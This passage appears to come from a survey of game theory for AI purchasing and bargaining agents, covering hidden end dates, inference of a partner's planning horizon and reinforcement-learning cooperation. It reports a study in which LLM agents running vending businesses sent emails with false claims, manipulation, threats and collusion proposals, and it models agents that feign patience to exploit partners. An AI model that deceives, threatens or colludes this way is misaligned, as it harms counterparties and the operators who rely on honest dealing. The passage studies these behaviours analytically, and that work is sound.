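This arrangement lets one agent exploit the other for one round. When A pads its last order, B has usually ordered honestly and gets 0 that week. In a long relationship the loss hardly matters, provided that one bad week can't do lasting damage.

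### When the end dates are linked

Agents' end dates are often correlated. Two firms may hold contracts with the same supplier that expire on the same day. Two agents may run on a model that its provider will retire in June, or on a marketplace that is about to close. If two operators each rent an agent for ninety days and both start on the first of the month, the agents leave on the same day, although nobody planned it. Quarterly targets have a similar effect when two firms both close their books on 31 March.

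Salmi represents such links with α, the probability that both agents have the same last round. With probability 1−α, their dates are independent as before. In A's second-last round, if B has the same end date, B will defect next week regardless, and an honest order this week is wasted. A must therefore judge how likely the dates are to be separate.

That probability is lower than 1−α. In Salmi's model, relationships end equally often whether the dates are shared or separate. When they are separate, though, about half of all relationships end because the *other* agent leaves. An agent that has nearly reached its own date therefore has some evidence that the date is shared. For q close to 1, the odds of a shared date double, from α : (1−α) to 2α : (1−α), so the probability of separate dates is (1−α)/(1+α). A gains by cooperating if

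b × (1−α)/(1+α) > c, that is, α < (b−c)/(b+c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit on α is 1/2. At that point the chance of separate dates is one third, so the expected benefit of 3 × 1/3 only equals the cost. Once α reaches this limit, simple triggers fail however long the agents expect to stay. The limit is lower for agents that are less likely to stay, and at q = 0.577 simple triggers fail with any correlation.

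Above the limit, the agents need a more complicated strategy to cooperate. Salmi proves that for any α below 1 there is an equilibrium in which the agents' average payoff approaches that of full cooperation as q approaches 1. Each agent cooperates for certain until its own end date is a fixed number of rounds away, then chooses at random each round between cooperating and defecting. After any defection, both agents defect.

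The numbers are easy to calculate in a variant of Salmi's model where both agents have the same end date and each has a 90% chance of knowing it. For example, both agents could run on a model that its provider is about to retire, and their operators may or may not have passed on the notice. An agent that doesn't know the date keeps cooperating as long as its partner does. With b = 3 and c = 1, Salmi's condition gives the following figures for the last five rounds, from the viewpoint of an agent that knows the date and has not defected.

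| Round | Chance that the partner has cooperated up to and including this round | If it has, chance that it doesn't know the date |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth from last | 90% | 11% |
| Fourth from last | 33% | 30% |
| Third from last | 30% | 33% |
| Second from last | 11% | 90% |
| Last | 10% | 100% |

Informed agents stop cooperating as the end approaches, so a partner that is still cooperating is increasingly likely to be uninformed and therefore worth cooperating with. In each of the four rounds before the last, an informed agent sees a one-third chance that its partner will cooperate both now and in the next round. By placing an honest order, the agent then gives up 1 and gains 1 on average, so it is indifferent and willing to choose at random.

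If each agent has a 99% chance of knowing the date, the uncertain phase lasts nine rounds instead of five, and at 99.9% it lasts thirteen. Its length does not depend on the length of the relationship, so at 99.9% two agents with a hundred orders ahead of them would still be certain to cooperate in the first 87. At 100% they would not cooperate at all. A small doubt therefore makes cooperation possible here, whereas it spread until it destroyed cooperation when agents were estimating each other's discount factors.

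Deployed agents are unlikely to randomise at exactly these rates, and they could settle on defecting from the first round, which is also an equilibrium. Human behaviour roughly parallels the model. Salmi notes that people in experiments with a fixed number of rounds often cooperate until shortly before the end, and that the decline starts earlier once they have played before. The earlier decline fits the model if experienced players are more likely to share a view of when the game ends.

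Salmi also says the result would probably fail if agents learn each other's dates just by waiting, or if the dates become more closely linked over time, because the uncertain phase then grows to take up more of the relationship. An operator can counter this by staggering start dates or contract lengths, which lowers α directly.

### Dividing a surplus once

Private deadlines do much more harm when agents meet only once to divide a fixed sum. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, analysed automated agents that can make or accept offers at any moment, each with a firm deadline that the other cannot see. In the only equilibrium outcome, both agents wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent facing it concedes everything.

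Suppose two agents can save their firms $10,000 by combining a shipment, and must agree on how to divide the money. Agent A has to settle by three o'clock and agent B by five, but each knows only its own deadline. If A offers an even split at noon, B can infer that A is short of time, since an agent with the whole afternoon left could hold out for more. B therefore refuses and waits for a better offer. If B did accept, A would learn that it had offered too much and could have outwaited B. So neither makes a serious offer, and at three o'clock A concedes the whole $10,000 to B.

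Patience doesn't help either agent here. Sandholm and Vulkan found that in most cases an agent's payoff does not depend on its discount factor. But waiting can lose the agents a lot if the saving shrinks during the afternoon or the last-minute message arrives late. If both agents knew both deadlines, B would still have the stronger position, but A would have nothing to hide and could settle at noon.

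In both settings, private deadlines let an agent near its end gain by acting like one with plenty of time. A purchasing agent does this by continuing to order honestly, which benefits its partner, while a bargaining agent does it by refusing to make an offer, which benefits nobody. Whether private deadlines help therefore depends on how an agent with plenty of time would act.

The waiting result applies to pure division, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. Many real negotiations cover several terms, some of which can benefit both sides, and language-model agents may fail to settle these simply because they lose track of time. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a hiring package within four to six minutes. Both agents knew the limit but had no clock. Pairs that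 were told the limit only at the start closed 12 of 300 deals. Pairs that also saw the remaining time at every turn closed 97 of 300, although their opening offers were worth almost the same. When the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes, agents closed 98 to 100% of deals, so they were evidently able to negotiate.

### How language-model agents behave near an end

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that cooperation between two Gemini agents declined as a known last round approached. The agents repeatedly chose how much to produce, and a larger total lowered the price for both. From each choice, the researchers calculated how much weight the agent appeared to give its partner's profit, where 0 meant maximising only its own profit and 1 meant valuing both profits equally. The weight had reached 1 by round 5, but for one agent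 it fell to 0.6 in round 9 and 0 in the final round.

Yao and colleagues model the decline as proportional to the number of rounds left. In a ten-round game, their formula already falls to 0.6 by round 5 and 0.2 by round 9, so the reported choices look more like a sudden drop at the end than a steady decline. Those choices come from individual games, so the shape of the curve is uncertain.

Models told the same end date can respond to it differently. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games and told them in the prompt that there would be ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in round 1 and still did so 57% of the time in round 10, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments. GPT-5 Nano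 cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. This matches what backward induction prescribes, but Affonso attributes it to the model treating each round as a separate decision.

Smaller models may ignore which round they are in. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when its instructions described an open-ended game than when they described a fixed number of rounds, but it did not defect more in the last round. Even smaller models behaved the same under both descriptions.

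For agents like Gemini 3 Pro, then, a public end date reduces cooperation by roughly one round, much less than backward induction implies. That may not hold for later versions. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50% to 1.5% over successive versions, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%. An upgrade could therefore change how an agent behaves in its last weeks even if its contract stays the same.

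Leaving the end date out of the prompt has had mixed results. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the agents saw the current round number but didn't know when the game would stop. Average cooperation stayed between 89 and 95% through the fifteenth and last round. But Yao and colleagues found that agents without a stated number of rounds switched erratically between short-term and long-term play.

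In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend over a simulated year of commerce. They analysed 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses and classed about one in eight as misaligned, meaning that it contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. They had expected misaligned emails to become more common during the year, but the odds that an email was misaligned fell by about a tenth every 30 days (odds ratio 0.895, 95% confidence interval 0.836 to 0.959). Over a full year, that would reduce the odds to roughly a quarter of their starting level.

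Li and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the decline. Agents may test their counterparts early on and then settle into a routine. They may put less effort into influencing each other as the end approaches. Or the worst-behaved agents may go bankrupt, leaving better-behaved ones to write the later emails. Bankruptcy can't account for the whole decline, because the decline also appears when the researchers compare each agent only with itself.

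The commerce study doesn't contradict the drop that Yao and colleagues found. A single trend fitted to twelve months could easily miss a rise in the last few days, when a theory of deadlines would predict one. The two studies also measure different things. In the commerce study, a proposal to fix prices counts as misaligned even though it is an attempt at cooperation between the two sellers, so fewer misaligned emails need not mean that the agents cooperated more.

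### Which end dates to announce

For agents that deal with each other repeatedly, the sensible default is to keep each agent's end date from its counterparts. Salmi gives employers similar advice: telling workers privately that a collaboration will end may disrupt it less than a public announcement. An operator can also withhold the date from the agent itself if the agent doesn't need it for planning. In theory that removes even the last-round defection, but given the erratic play that Yao and colleagues saw, the operator should try it out first. (The rule covers end dates only; two patient agents can gain from learning each other's discount factors.)

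The main exception is one-off bargaining, where the platform should set one limit that both agents can see, count it in turns where possible, and show how many turns remain. A firm shouldn't reveal an early deadline on its own, because its counterpart could then wait for it to concede. Sandholm and Vulkan propose a protocol that reaches the same lopsided split but gives each agent a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the other does.

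Secrecy is also a poor choice when the last defection could do serious harm. If a padded order would stop the other firm's production line, that firm needs notice before its partner leaves. Since cooperation may end as soon as the notice arrives, the notice period should be no longer than that firm needs to find another supplier. Smaller final orders would limit the damage during that period.

Sometimes both sides already know the end date because it is in a contract they signed. The operators can still change what happens on that date. If a contract renews each month with a substantial probability, no month is certain to be the last, and the agents are again in an open-ended game. When a model's retirement sets the date, an operator can move the agent's memory and trading record to the replacement model. The relationship then continues, and a padded order in the old model's last week still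 has consequences.

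## How agents infer each other's horizon during play

An agent that doesn't know its partner's horizon can learn about it from the partner's moves, because long-horizon and short-horizon agents often behave differently in the same position. It learns nothing when both types would behave the same way, and a short-horizon agent sometimes has good reason to behave like a long-horizon one.

### What a single move reveals

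Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.4 to its partner being long-horizon. It expects a long-horizon partner to cooperate in the first round with probability 0.95, and a short-horizon partner to do so with probability 0.2. If the partner cooperates, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is long-horizon:

(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76.

After a partner cooperates, the probability that it has a long horizon is the chance of meeting a long-horizon partner that cooperates, divided by the chance of meeting any partner that cooperates. In the standard game, an agent with δ = 1/2 needs at least a 50% chance of a cooperating partner to cooperate itself, so seeing its partner cooperate once could change its next move.

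If the partner had defected, the probability that it has a long horizon would have fallen to 0.02/0.50, or 4%. The drop is this large because the agent expects long-horizon partners to defect rarely. That expectation is risky, since a long-horizon agent may open with a defection when it doubts its partner. If half of all long-horizon agents open this way, a defection lowers the probability only to 29%, and a cooperative move raises it only to 62.5%.

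### When a short-horizon agent imitates a patient one

The 76% estimate also depends on short-horizon agents cooperating only 20% of the time. If they cooperate 95% of the time, as patient agents do, seeing an agent cooperate doesn't help identify its type, and the probability should stay at 40%. An agent that still assumes 20% will wrongly raise it to 76%.

Whether a short-horizon agent benefits from imitating a patient one depends on what makes its horizon short. In the standard game, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point this round and can gain 3 points next round, when it gets 4 from a trusting partner instead of 1. If the agent has a constant discount factor δ, imitation is worthwhile only if 3δ is at least 1, so δ must be at least 1/3. Lasting cooperation has the same threshold, so with these payoffs an agent too impatient to sustain cooperation also has no reason to imitate a patient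 agent.

A private deadline changes this, because an agent that hides its last round can gain by cooperating until then. For example, a purchasing agent might order honestly for twelve weeks and then pad its thirteenth and last order. A partner that applies the 0.95 and 0.2 rates every week is 94% sure after two honest orders that it faces a long-horizon agent. After twelve, it puts the chance that it is wrong at less than one in 80 million, even though the agent will pad its next order.

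The partner didn't consider a type of agent that cooperates until its last order, and more observations of the same kind wouldn't have corrected that mistake. If the partner had included this type from the start, twelve honest orders would not have ruled it out, and the partner could have limited how much it had at stake in any one week.

### A first move that only a patient agent would make

A move reveals a long horizon if it gives up more than a short-horizon agent could hope to recover. Example 5.4 in Maor and Solan contains such a move. Both agents know that agent 1 has δ = 1/2. Agent 2 has δ = 1/2 with a probability below 50%, and otherwise δ = 1/4, and only agent 2 knows which. Agent 1 is too unsure of agent 2's δ to cooperate in the first round, so grim trigger from the start produces no cooperation.

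In the equilibrium that Maor and Solan construct, agent 1 always defects in the first round. If agent 2 has δ = 1/2, it cooperates anyway and gets 0. Agent 1 then knows that agent 2 is patient, and both play grim trigger from round two, with agent 2 ignoring the first defection. If agent 2 has δ = 1/4, both agents defect in every round.

Neither kind of agent 2 gains by acting like the other. At δ = 1/2, the costly first move leads to a total of 0 + 1/2 × 6 = 3, while constant defection is worth 2. At δ = 1/4, constant defection is worth 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3. An imitator with δ = 1/4 would get 0 in round one, 4 in round two by defecting on agent 1, and 1 in each later round, which is worth

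1/4 × 4 + (1/4)² × 4/3 = 13/12.

(Maor and Solan print the value of constant defection as 2 here as well, which is the figure for δ = 1/2. Their conclusion holds with the correct figure, because 4/3 is still more than 13/12.)

The patient agent ends up with 3 after revealing its δ through play, but it would have had 6 if agent 1 had known δ from the start.

With other payoffs, a cooperative move can fail to distinguish a long-horizon agent from a short-horizon one. If defecting on a cooperator earned 10 instead of 4, an agent with δ = 1/4 could give up 1 point in round one for a gain worth 2.25 in round two, so it would imitate a long-horizon agent. Agent 1 could prevent this by waiting for two cooperative moves before responding. The short-horizon agent would then give up 1.25 to gain only 0.56, while an agent with δ = 0.9 would give up 1.9 for cooperation worth an extra 16.2.

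Example 5.4 has only one agent with a hidden horizon, but the same arithmetic applies to the marketplace where 45% of agents have δ = 1/2, the rest have δ = 1/4, and neither partner knows which kind it has met. The agents there could not both cooperate in the first round, but they can start cooperating by taking turns. If the first agent is patient, it cooperates in round one. If the second is patient too, it responds by cooperating in round two while the first defects, and both cooperate from round three.

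The first agent gives up 1 point in round one. If its partner is patient, it gains 3 extra points in round two and 2 in every later round, a discounted total of 2.5 at δ = 1/2. The chance of a patient partner is 45%, so the expected gain is 1.125, slightly more than the point given up. Agents with δ = 1/4 would lose by imitating, whether they went first or second. But a patient agent expects a total of about 3.6 if it goes second and only 2.1 if it goes first, so the marketplace would have to assign the order.

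### Partners that plan different numbers of steps

So far, an agent has only had to infer whether its partner is patient. Partners can also differ in how fair they want to be and how carefully they reason about others, and all three traits affect the same moves. Hula, Montague and Dayan modelled all three together in a trust game in *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2018, first appeared in 2015). In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back.

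Each simulated player has a level of guilt, which measures how much it dislikes earning more than its partner, and a depth of reasoning about others. At depth 0 it tries to work out how guilt-prone its partner is, at depth 1 it allows for its partner doing the same, and at depth 2 it allows for a depth-1 partner. Its planning horizon is the number of steps it looks ahead, either zero, two or seven, and it doesn't discount future payoffs.

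Players update their beliefs only about their partner's guilt, not about its planning horizon. Each player assumes that its partner plans as far ahead as it does itself, which simplifies the calculation but is false in every mixed-horizon pair.

When both players had high guilt, pairs that planned seven steps ahead began to cooperate sooner than pairs that planned two, and earned more. Long planning also made it easier for a trustee with moderate guilt to exploit the investor. The trustee first returned more than a fair share, which Hula and colleagues call coaxing, then kept more for itself once the investor trusted it. A trustee that planned only two steps ahead tried the same thing but began keeping more too early, so it built much less trust.

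The investor did worst when it planned two steps ahead and the trustee planned seven. Although this investor reasoned about others more deeply than the trustee did and should have been able to recognise the deception, the trustee exploited it for almost the whole game. An investor that reasoned just as deeply but planned seven steps ahead reduced its offers soon after the trustee became greedy. Deeper reasoning about the trustee's motives therefore did not make up for the shorter planning horizon. The two-step investor also assumed that its partner planned only two steps ahead, which may have contributed, since such a trustee would have shown its greed sooner.

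Hula and colleagues also tested whether an outside observer could recover the players' settings from ten rounds of play. The observer identified guilt very reliably. Its biggest error was to classify investors that planned seven steps ahead as two-step planners when their trustee planned only two. A long-planning investor had no way to benefit from its foresight with such a trustee, so it behaved like a short-planning one. Someone who wants to estimate an agent's horizon from its logs therefore needs to know who it was playing with. (Hula and colleagues add that people might really plan less far ahead with an erratic partner, in which case the lower estimate would be correct.)

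An agent's behaviour can also change in response to how its partner treats it. Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2017), in *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction*, extended the model after finding that it missed sudden breakdowns in human play. They used games between 93 healthy investors and 93 trustees, 55 of whom had borderline personality disorder. For investors paired with those 55 trustees, the earlier model overestimated investments by about 40%. In one game, the investor sent nothing after poor returns in rounds three and six.

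In the extended model, a player can become irritated when its partner does worse than expected, and may then refuse to cooperate and may reason less deeply about its partner. An observer who considers only horizons would see this sudden refusal as a short-horizon agent dropping its pretence, although the player may plan just as far ahead as before. The model doesn't establish whether AI agents behave similarly, but it illustrates the risk of assuming that a partner's type stays fixed.

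### Lookahead that moves forward each round

Economists have modeled players who foresee only part of a game. In Philippe Jehiel's work on limited forecasts, players predict only the next few rounds and choose their actions based on those predictions. Jeevant Rampal's *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* adds uncertainty about how far ahead the other players can see, which makes it especially relevant to agents whose planning horizons are hidden.

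The standard game shows why lookahead depth can be hard to infer. Suppose an agent simulates only one round beyond the current one, doesn't discount, and knows that its partner plays grim trigger. If it defects now, it gets 4 + 1 = 5 over the two rounds. If it cooperates now and defects next round, it gets 3 + 4 = 7. So it cooperates, intending to defect next round. But when that round arrives, the agent again looks one round ahead, faces the same comparison, and postpones its defection again.

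When an agent with a short planning window cooperates steadily, its partner cannot tell it from one that looks a hundred rounds ahead. The two behave differently only when a consequence falls outside the shorter window. If the partner needed three weeks to notice a padded order, an agent with a two-week window would pad immediately, because it would get 4 + 4 = 8 within that window, while the agent with the longer window would still order honestly.

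### Telling an accident from a deliberate defection

Accidents make each observation less informative, since a bad delivery can look like a padded order. With the rates from the first example and one move in ten going wrong, an apparently cooperative move raises the probability of a long-horizon partner from 40% to 69%, compared with 76% without accidents. An apparent defection lowers it to 11% instead of 4%.

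In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) studied agents that try to infer whether a partner meant to defect. The agents infer the partner's current intention, not its horizon, but any agent that infers horizons from noisy moves must solve this problem first. The game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a successful defection gives a payoff of 5, and each intended move flips with a fixed probability ε that the agents know.

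An agent in this analysis weighs the last h rounds together, where h is also its own planning horizon. It compares two explanations of the k defections it has seen. In the first, the partner meant to cooperate throughout and every defection was an accident. In the second, the partner meant to defect throughout and every cooperative move was an accident. Let p be the probability that a partner still intends to cooperate after a round in which both agents meant to. The first explanation then has a prior probability of pʰ, and the second gets the rest. The agent forgives the defections if

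pʰ × εᵏ(1−ε)ʰ⁻ᵏ > (1−pʰ) × (1−ε)ᵏεʰ⁻ᵏ.

At 10% noise, the agents had learned a p of 0.907 by round 500, which gives a pʰ of 0.614 over five rounds. Two defections are then about 14 times more likely to be accidents in a cooperative spell than part of a hostile one, so the agent forgives them. Three defections are nearly six times more likely to be part of a hostile spell than accidents.

For each window length, Mahadew and Shock calculated the largest number of defections an agent would forgive and the probability that cooperative intent lasts for the whole window.

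| Rounds in window | Defections forgiven at 5% noise | Defections forgiven at 10% noise | Defections forgiven at 15% noise | Chance that intent lasts at 5% noise | Chance that intent lasts at 10% noise | Chance that intent lasts at 15% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 95.4% | 90.7% | 76.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 91.0% | 82.3% | 57.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 86.8% | 74.6% | 44.1% |
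| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 82.8% | 67.7% | 33.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 79.0% | 61.4% | 25.5% |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 75.4% | 55.7% | 19.4% |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 71.9% | 50.5% | 14.8% |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 68.6% | 45.8% | 11.3% |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 65.5% | 41.5% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 62.4% | 37.7% | 6.5% |

A longer window makes it easier for an agent to tell accidents from hostility, because a few accidents stand out less in a longer record. But its partner is also less likely to have meant to cooperate throughout a longer window. At 15% noise, an agent with a one-round window retaliates after a single defection. An agent with a five-round window can forgive two defections, but the chance that its partner meant to cooperate in all five rounds is only about a quarter.

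When two of these agents played each other with five-round windows, they cooperated in 80%, 60% and 25% of rounds at the three noise levels. These rates closely match the probabilities that intent lasts, although Mahadew and Shock caution that three points can't establish the relationship. In their preliminary runs at 10% noise, however, agents with windows of three, five and ten rounds all cooperated 74% of the time, whereas the table implies a fall from 75% to 38%. Those runs were few and short, and the table applies the p learned with five-round windows to every length. Still, the experiments have not so far confirmed the calculated disadvantage of a longer window.

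How often the agents revised their model of the partner mattered far more in those runs. At 10% noise with a five-round window, agents that revised it every fifty rounds cooperated 74% of the time, compared with 17% for those that revised it every five rounds. Frequent revision let a few accidents change an agent's view of its partner.

Accurate inference can reduce cooperation when both agents use it. If one agent mistakes an accident for hostility and retaliates, the other correctly recognises the retaliation as deliberate and retaliates in turn. Cooperation between two such agents collapsed as noise rose from 10% to 15%, but it did not collapse suddenly when one of these agents played against tit-for-tat, which reacts to moves without forming beliefs about them.

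### What agents learn in the long run

In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer identified conditions under which agents learn to predict each other's play over repeated rounds. An agent's initial beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give a positive probability to every event that can really happen in the game. If the agent then updates by Bayes' rule, its predictions become accurate along the path that play actually takes. If every agent also responds optimally to its beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them could gain by changing strategy alone.

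The partner in the thirteen-week example violates this condition if it considers only agents that always cooperate and agents that always defect. It then gives zero probability to twelve honest orders followed by a padded one, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

John Nachbar showed that agents often can't both learn to predict each other after every possible history of play and respond optimally after each one. Thomas Norman showed that they need to do both only after histories that actually occur, though even this is impossible in some games.

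Language models pose another difficulty because they choose partly at random and don't reliably pick the action with the highest expected payoff. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends the result to such agents, each with its own private discount factor. An agent draws one hypothesis about its partner at random, with probability set by its current beliefs, and plays the best response to that hypothesis.

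Kang shows that when payoffs run from 0 to 1, an agent that relies on a single draw loses at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. If the agent assigns 76% probability to one hypothesis and 24% to the other, the bound is 0.36. At 99% and 1% it is 0.02, so the randomness matters less as the agent learns. Kang proves that such agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium along the path of play, without special training to do so.

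The proof assumes that each agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses that includes its partner's true strategy, and that play eventually singles out that strategy or one with the same consequences. It also assumes that agents see every move correctly and that the game never ends.

Kang tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open reasoning model, in five repeated games that included the Prisoner's Dilemma. One version of the agent sampled a hypothesis and planned ahead, another only predicted its partner's next move and responded to it, and a third was the unmodified model. Kang reports that the simulations confirmed the theory, which predicts that one-step reasoning generally can't sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. But the tests were favourable to the theory, because each agent played a copy of itself and chose from a short list of strategies that Kang had designed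 so that a single unexpected move would eliminate a wrong hypothesis.

The more basic limitation for two agents with hidden horizons is that constant defection is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two patient agents (δ = 0.99) defect from the first round because each thinks the other is impatient. Each soon predicts the other's moves perfectly and responds optimally to them, so the proof's conclusion holds. Yet neither has learned anything about the other's horizon, because patient and impatient agents both defect against a partner that always defects.

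### Agents that start from different beliefs

Agents from different developers may also start with different beliefs about a partner's horizon. There is often little evidence about that horizon before play, so two developers can reasonably choose quite different starting probabilities, or priors. This creates the prior selection problem, in which the agents need compatible priors but nothing in the game indicates which to choose.

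Suppose two agents both have δ = 1/2 and both cooperate in a trial round. Before the round, one assigned a 40% probability to its partner being long-horizon, and the other assigned 5%. Both use the rates from the first example, so the first agent's probability rises to 76% and the second's to only 20%. In the next round, the first cooperates and the second defects. If the first plays grim trigger, this defection ends their cooperation, although one more cooperative round would have raised the second agent's probability to 54%. With further play, the two agents' predictions will converge on defection.

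Different priors can do more damage when one agent makes a threat. Suppose an agent says it will stop trading permanently unless its partner accepts a smaller share. It expects the partner to see an 80% chance that the threat is genuine and give in. The partner sees only a 20% chance and refuses. If the threat was genuine, the agent carries it out and both lose all future trade with each other. If the agent had known its partner's estimate, it could have foreseen the refusal and not made the threat.

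Developers could give their agents the same starting probability by agreeing in advance on a rule for calculating it from a shared record. For example, a marketplace might publish how often its past trading relationships lasted beyond a year, and both agents could start from that figure. The developers would not have to reveal anything else about how their agents work. Averaging the probabilities the agents report wouldn't work, because an agent that is threatened gains by claiming not to believe the threat.

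## How training and planning depth affect cooperation

An agent trained by reinforcement learning tries actions and comes to prefer those that have earned the most reward, rather than calculating a belief threshold. Its policy can therefore fail to cooperate where that calculation would allow it, even when both agents have long horizons and neither has reason to doubt the other.

### Why learners settle on defection

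Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps an estimate of the total discounted reward for each action in each situation. After every round, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took a small way towards

reward received + δ × (highest estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate, α, sets how much each update changes the agent's estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it explores by picking an action at random.

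Suppose an agent starts with every estimate at zero and α = 0.1, and its partner is cooperating in the standard game. Cooperating once raises the agent's estimate for cooperating to 0.3, while defecting once raises its estimate for defecting to 0.4. At δ = 0.99, lasting cooperation is worth 300 and defecting now only 103, but the agent's estimates don't yet reflect this because its estimates for later rounds are still zero. Researchers call the task of tracing a later reward back to the action that earned it the credit assignment problem.

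Agents with longer horizons would gain more from cooperation, but they learn its value more slowly. If two agents cooperate in every round, their estimate of the value of cooperating gets halfway to the true value after about 14 rounds at δ = 0.5, 690 rounds at δ = 0.99 and 6,900 rounds at δ = 0.999.

The partner is learning too. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained agents that each treated the other as part of the environment. As the partner learns, that environment changes, and the agent's estimates from earlier rounds go out of date. A purchasing agent that learned to pad its orders while its counterpart was padding has a low estimate of the value of honest orders. It will correct that estimate only in the rare rounds when it explores, even if the counterpart has since become willing to cooperate.

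Exploration also undermines cooperation. Developers usually start training with a lot of it, so at first each agent faces a partner whose moves are close to coin flips. Against a coin flip, defecting is the better choice because it earns 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.5 for cooperating, and nothing the agent does affects the partner's next move. By the time exploration has declined, both agents may have learned to defect. Even late in training, if two cooperative agents both explore with ε = 0.1, each defects unintentionally in 5% of rounds, so at least one of them does so in almost one round in ten.

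### Learners that did worse than chance

Independent learners can fail badly even with a high discount factor and no difference in horizons. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) had two to ten Q-learning agents compete repeatedly for a single prize. In each episode, an agent could move towards the prize or hold back. An agent that arrived alone got 100. If some but not all of the agents arrived together, each of them got a small share, and if all arrived together, nobody got anything, so the best arrangement was to take turns.

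The agents had δ = 0.999 and trained for between 1,000 and about 385,000 episodes, depending on the number of agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues scored turn-taking over every run of *n* consecutive episodes, where *n* is the number of agents. A run gets full marks if each agent wins alone once, and loses marks for ties and repeat winners. On this measure, the trained agents scored 34 to 74% below agents that moved at random. With three agents, random play scored 0.359 and the Q-learners scored 0.134. A version that used neural networks instead of tables scored 0.126.

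These figures measure turn-taking, not income. The agents' total rewards were often quite equal, with a fairness ratio above 0.9, so an operator who looked only at totals would have missed the failure. Giving agents information about who had won the previous episode had an uneven effect. On a stricter measure that counts only solo wins, ten agents scored 92% below chance without this information and 10% below with it. Five agents with it still scored 76% below chance.

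The discount factor (δ = 0.999) may have mattered less here than its size suggests. An agent that holds back earns nothing in the current episode and can benefit only in a later one. Q-learning estimates normally stop at the end of an episode. If they did here, the agents gave no weight to later episodes, and the high δ made them patient only about the few steps before one of them reached the prize. A developer who sets a high δ but trains in short, separate episodes can make the same mistake with purchasing agents.

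### When valuing the future stabilises cooperation

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out when cooperation is stable among learning agents. They assume every agent follows a candidate rule, calculate each agent's expected return from each action in each situation, and check whether the rule's action is always strictly the best. If it is, learning corrects small disturbances and the agents keep to the rule. The test works for Q-learning and for actor-critic learning, which adjusts the policy directly, using value estimates as a guide.

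In their repeated game, as in Salmi's, cooperating costs *c* and gives the partner *b* (1 and 3 in the standard game). Each agent sees only what both did in the previous round. When exploration is very rare, only three rules can pass the test:

- Always defecting passes at any δ.
- Grim trigger passes if δ > *c*/*b*, which is 1/3 in the standard game, as before.
- Win-stay, lose-shift passes if δ > *c*/(*b*−*c*), which is 1/2 in the standard game.

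An agent that uses win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both agents made the same move last time and defects if they made different ones. One defection therefore leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again. The defector gains 1 point now and loses 2 next round, so defecting lowers its total discounted payoff if δ is more than 1/2. This punishment is much milder than grim trigger's, so the agents need to be more patient.

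Tit-for-tat isn't stable. Against a partner that uses it, a patient agent does best to cooperate every time, even after a defection, so it has no reason to learn the retaliation that makes tit-for-tat work. Always cooperating isn't stable either, because it leaves the agent open to exploitation. Designers shouldn't expect trained agents to arrive at tit-for-tat by themselves.

Exploration changes these conditions considerably. The table shows the results of applying Geng and colleagues' formulas to the standard game, along with the long-run share of rounds in which both agents would cooperate if they followed each rule and kept exploring.

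| Exploration rate (ε) | Grim trigger is stable for δ | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Win-stay, lose-shift is stable for δ | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.338 to 0.995 | 0.25% | above 0.513 | 98% |
| 10% | 0.390 to 0.966 | 2.5% | above 0.654 | 82% |
| 20% | 0.463 to 0.962 | 5% | above 0.893 | 67% |

Grim trigger can be stable and still produce almost no cooperation, because a single exploratory defection starts a very long run of mutual defection. It also stops being stable if δ is too high. These agents remember only the last round, so cooperation restarts if both happen to cooperate at once. A very patient agent can therefore cooperate on purpose during the punishment, losing 1 point each time, until its partner explores in the same round. At ε = 0.1, this is worthwhile when δ is above 0.966, so the agent stops following the rule.

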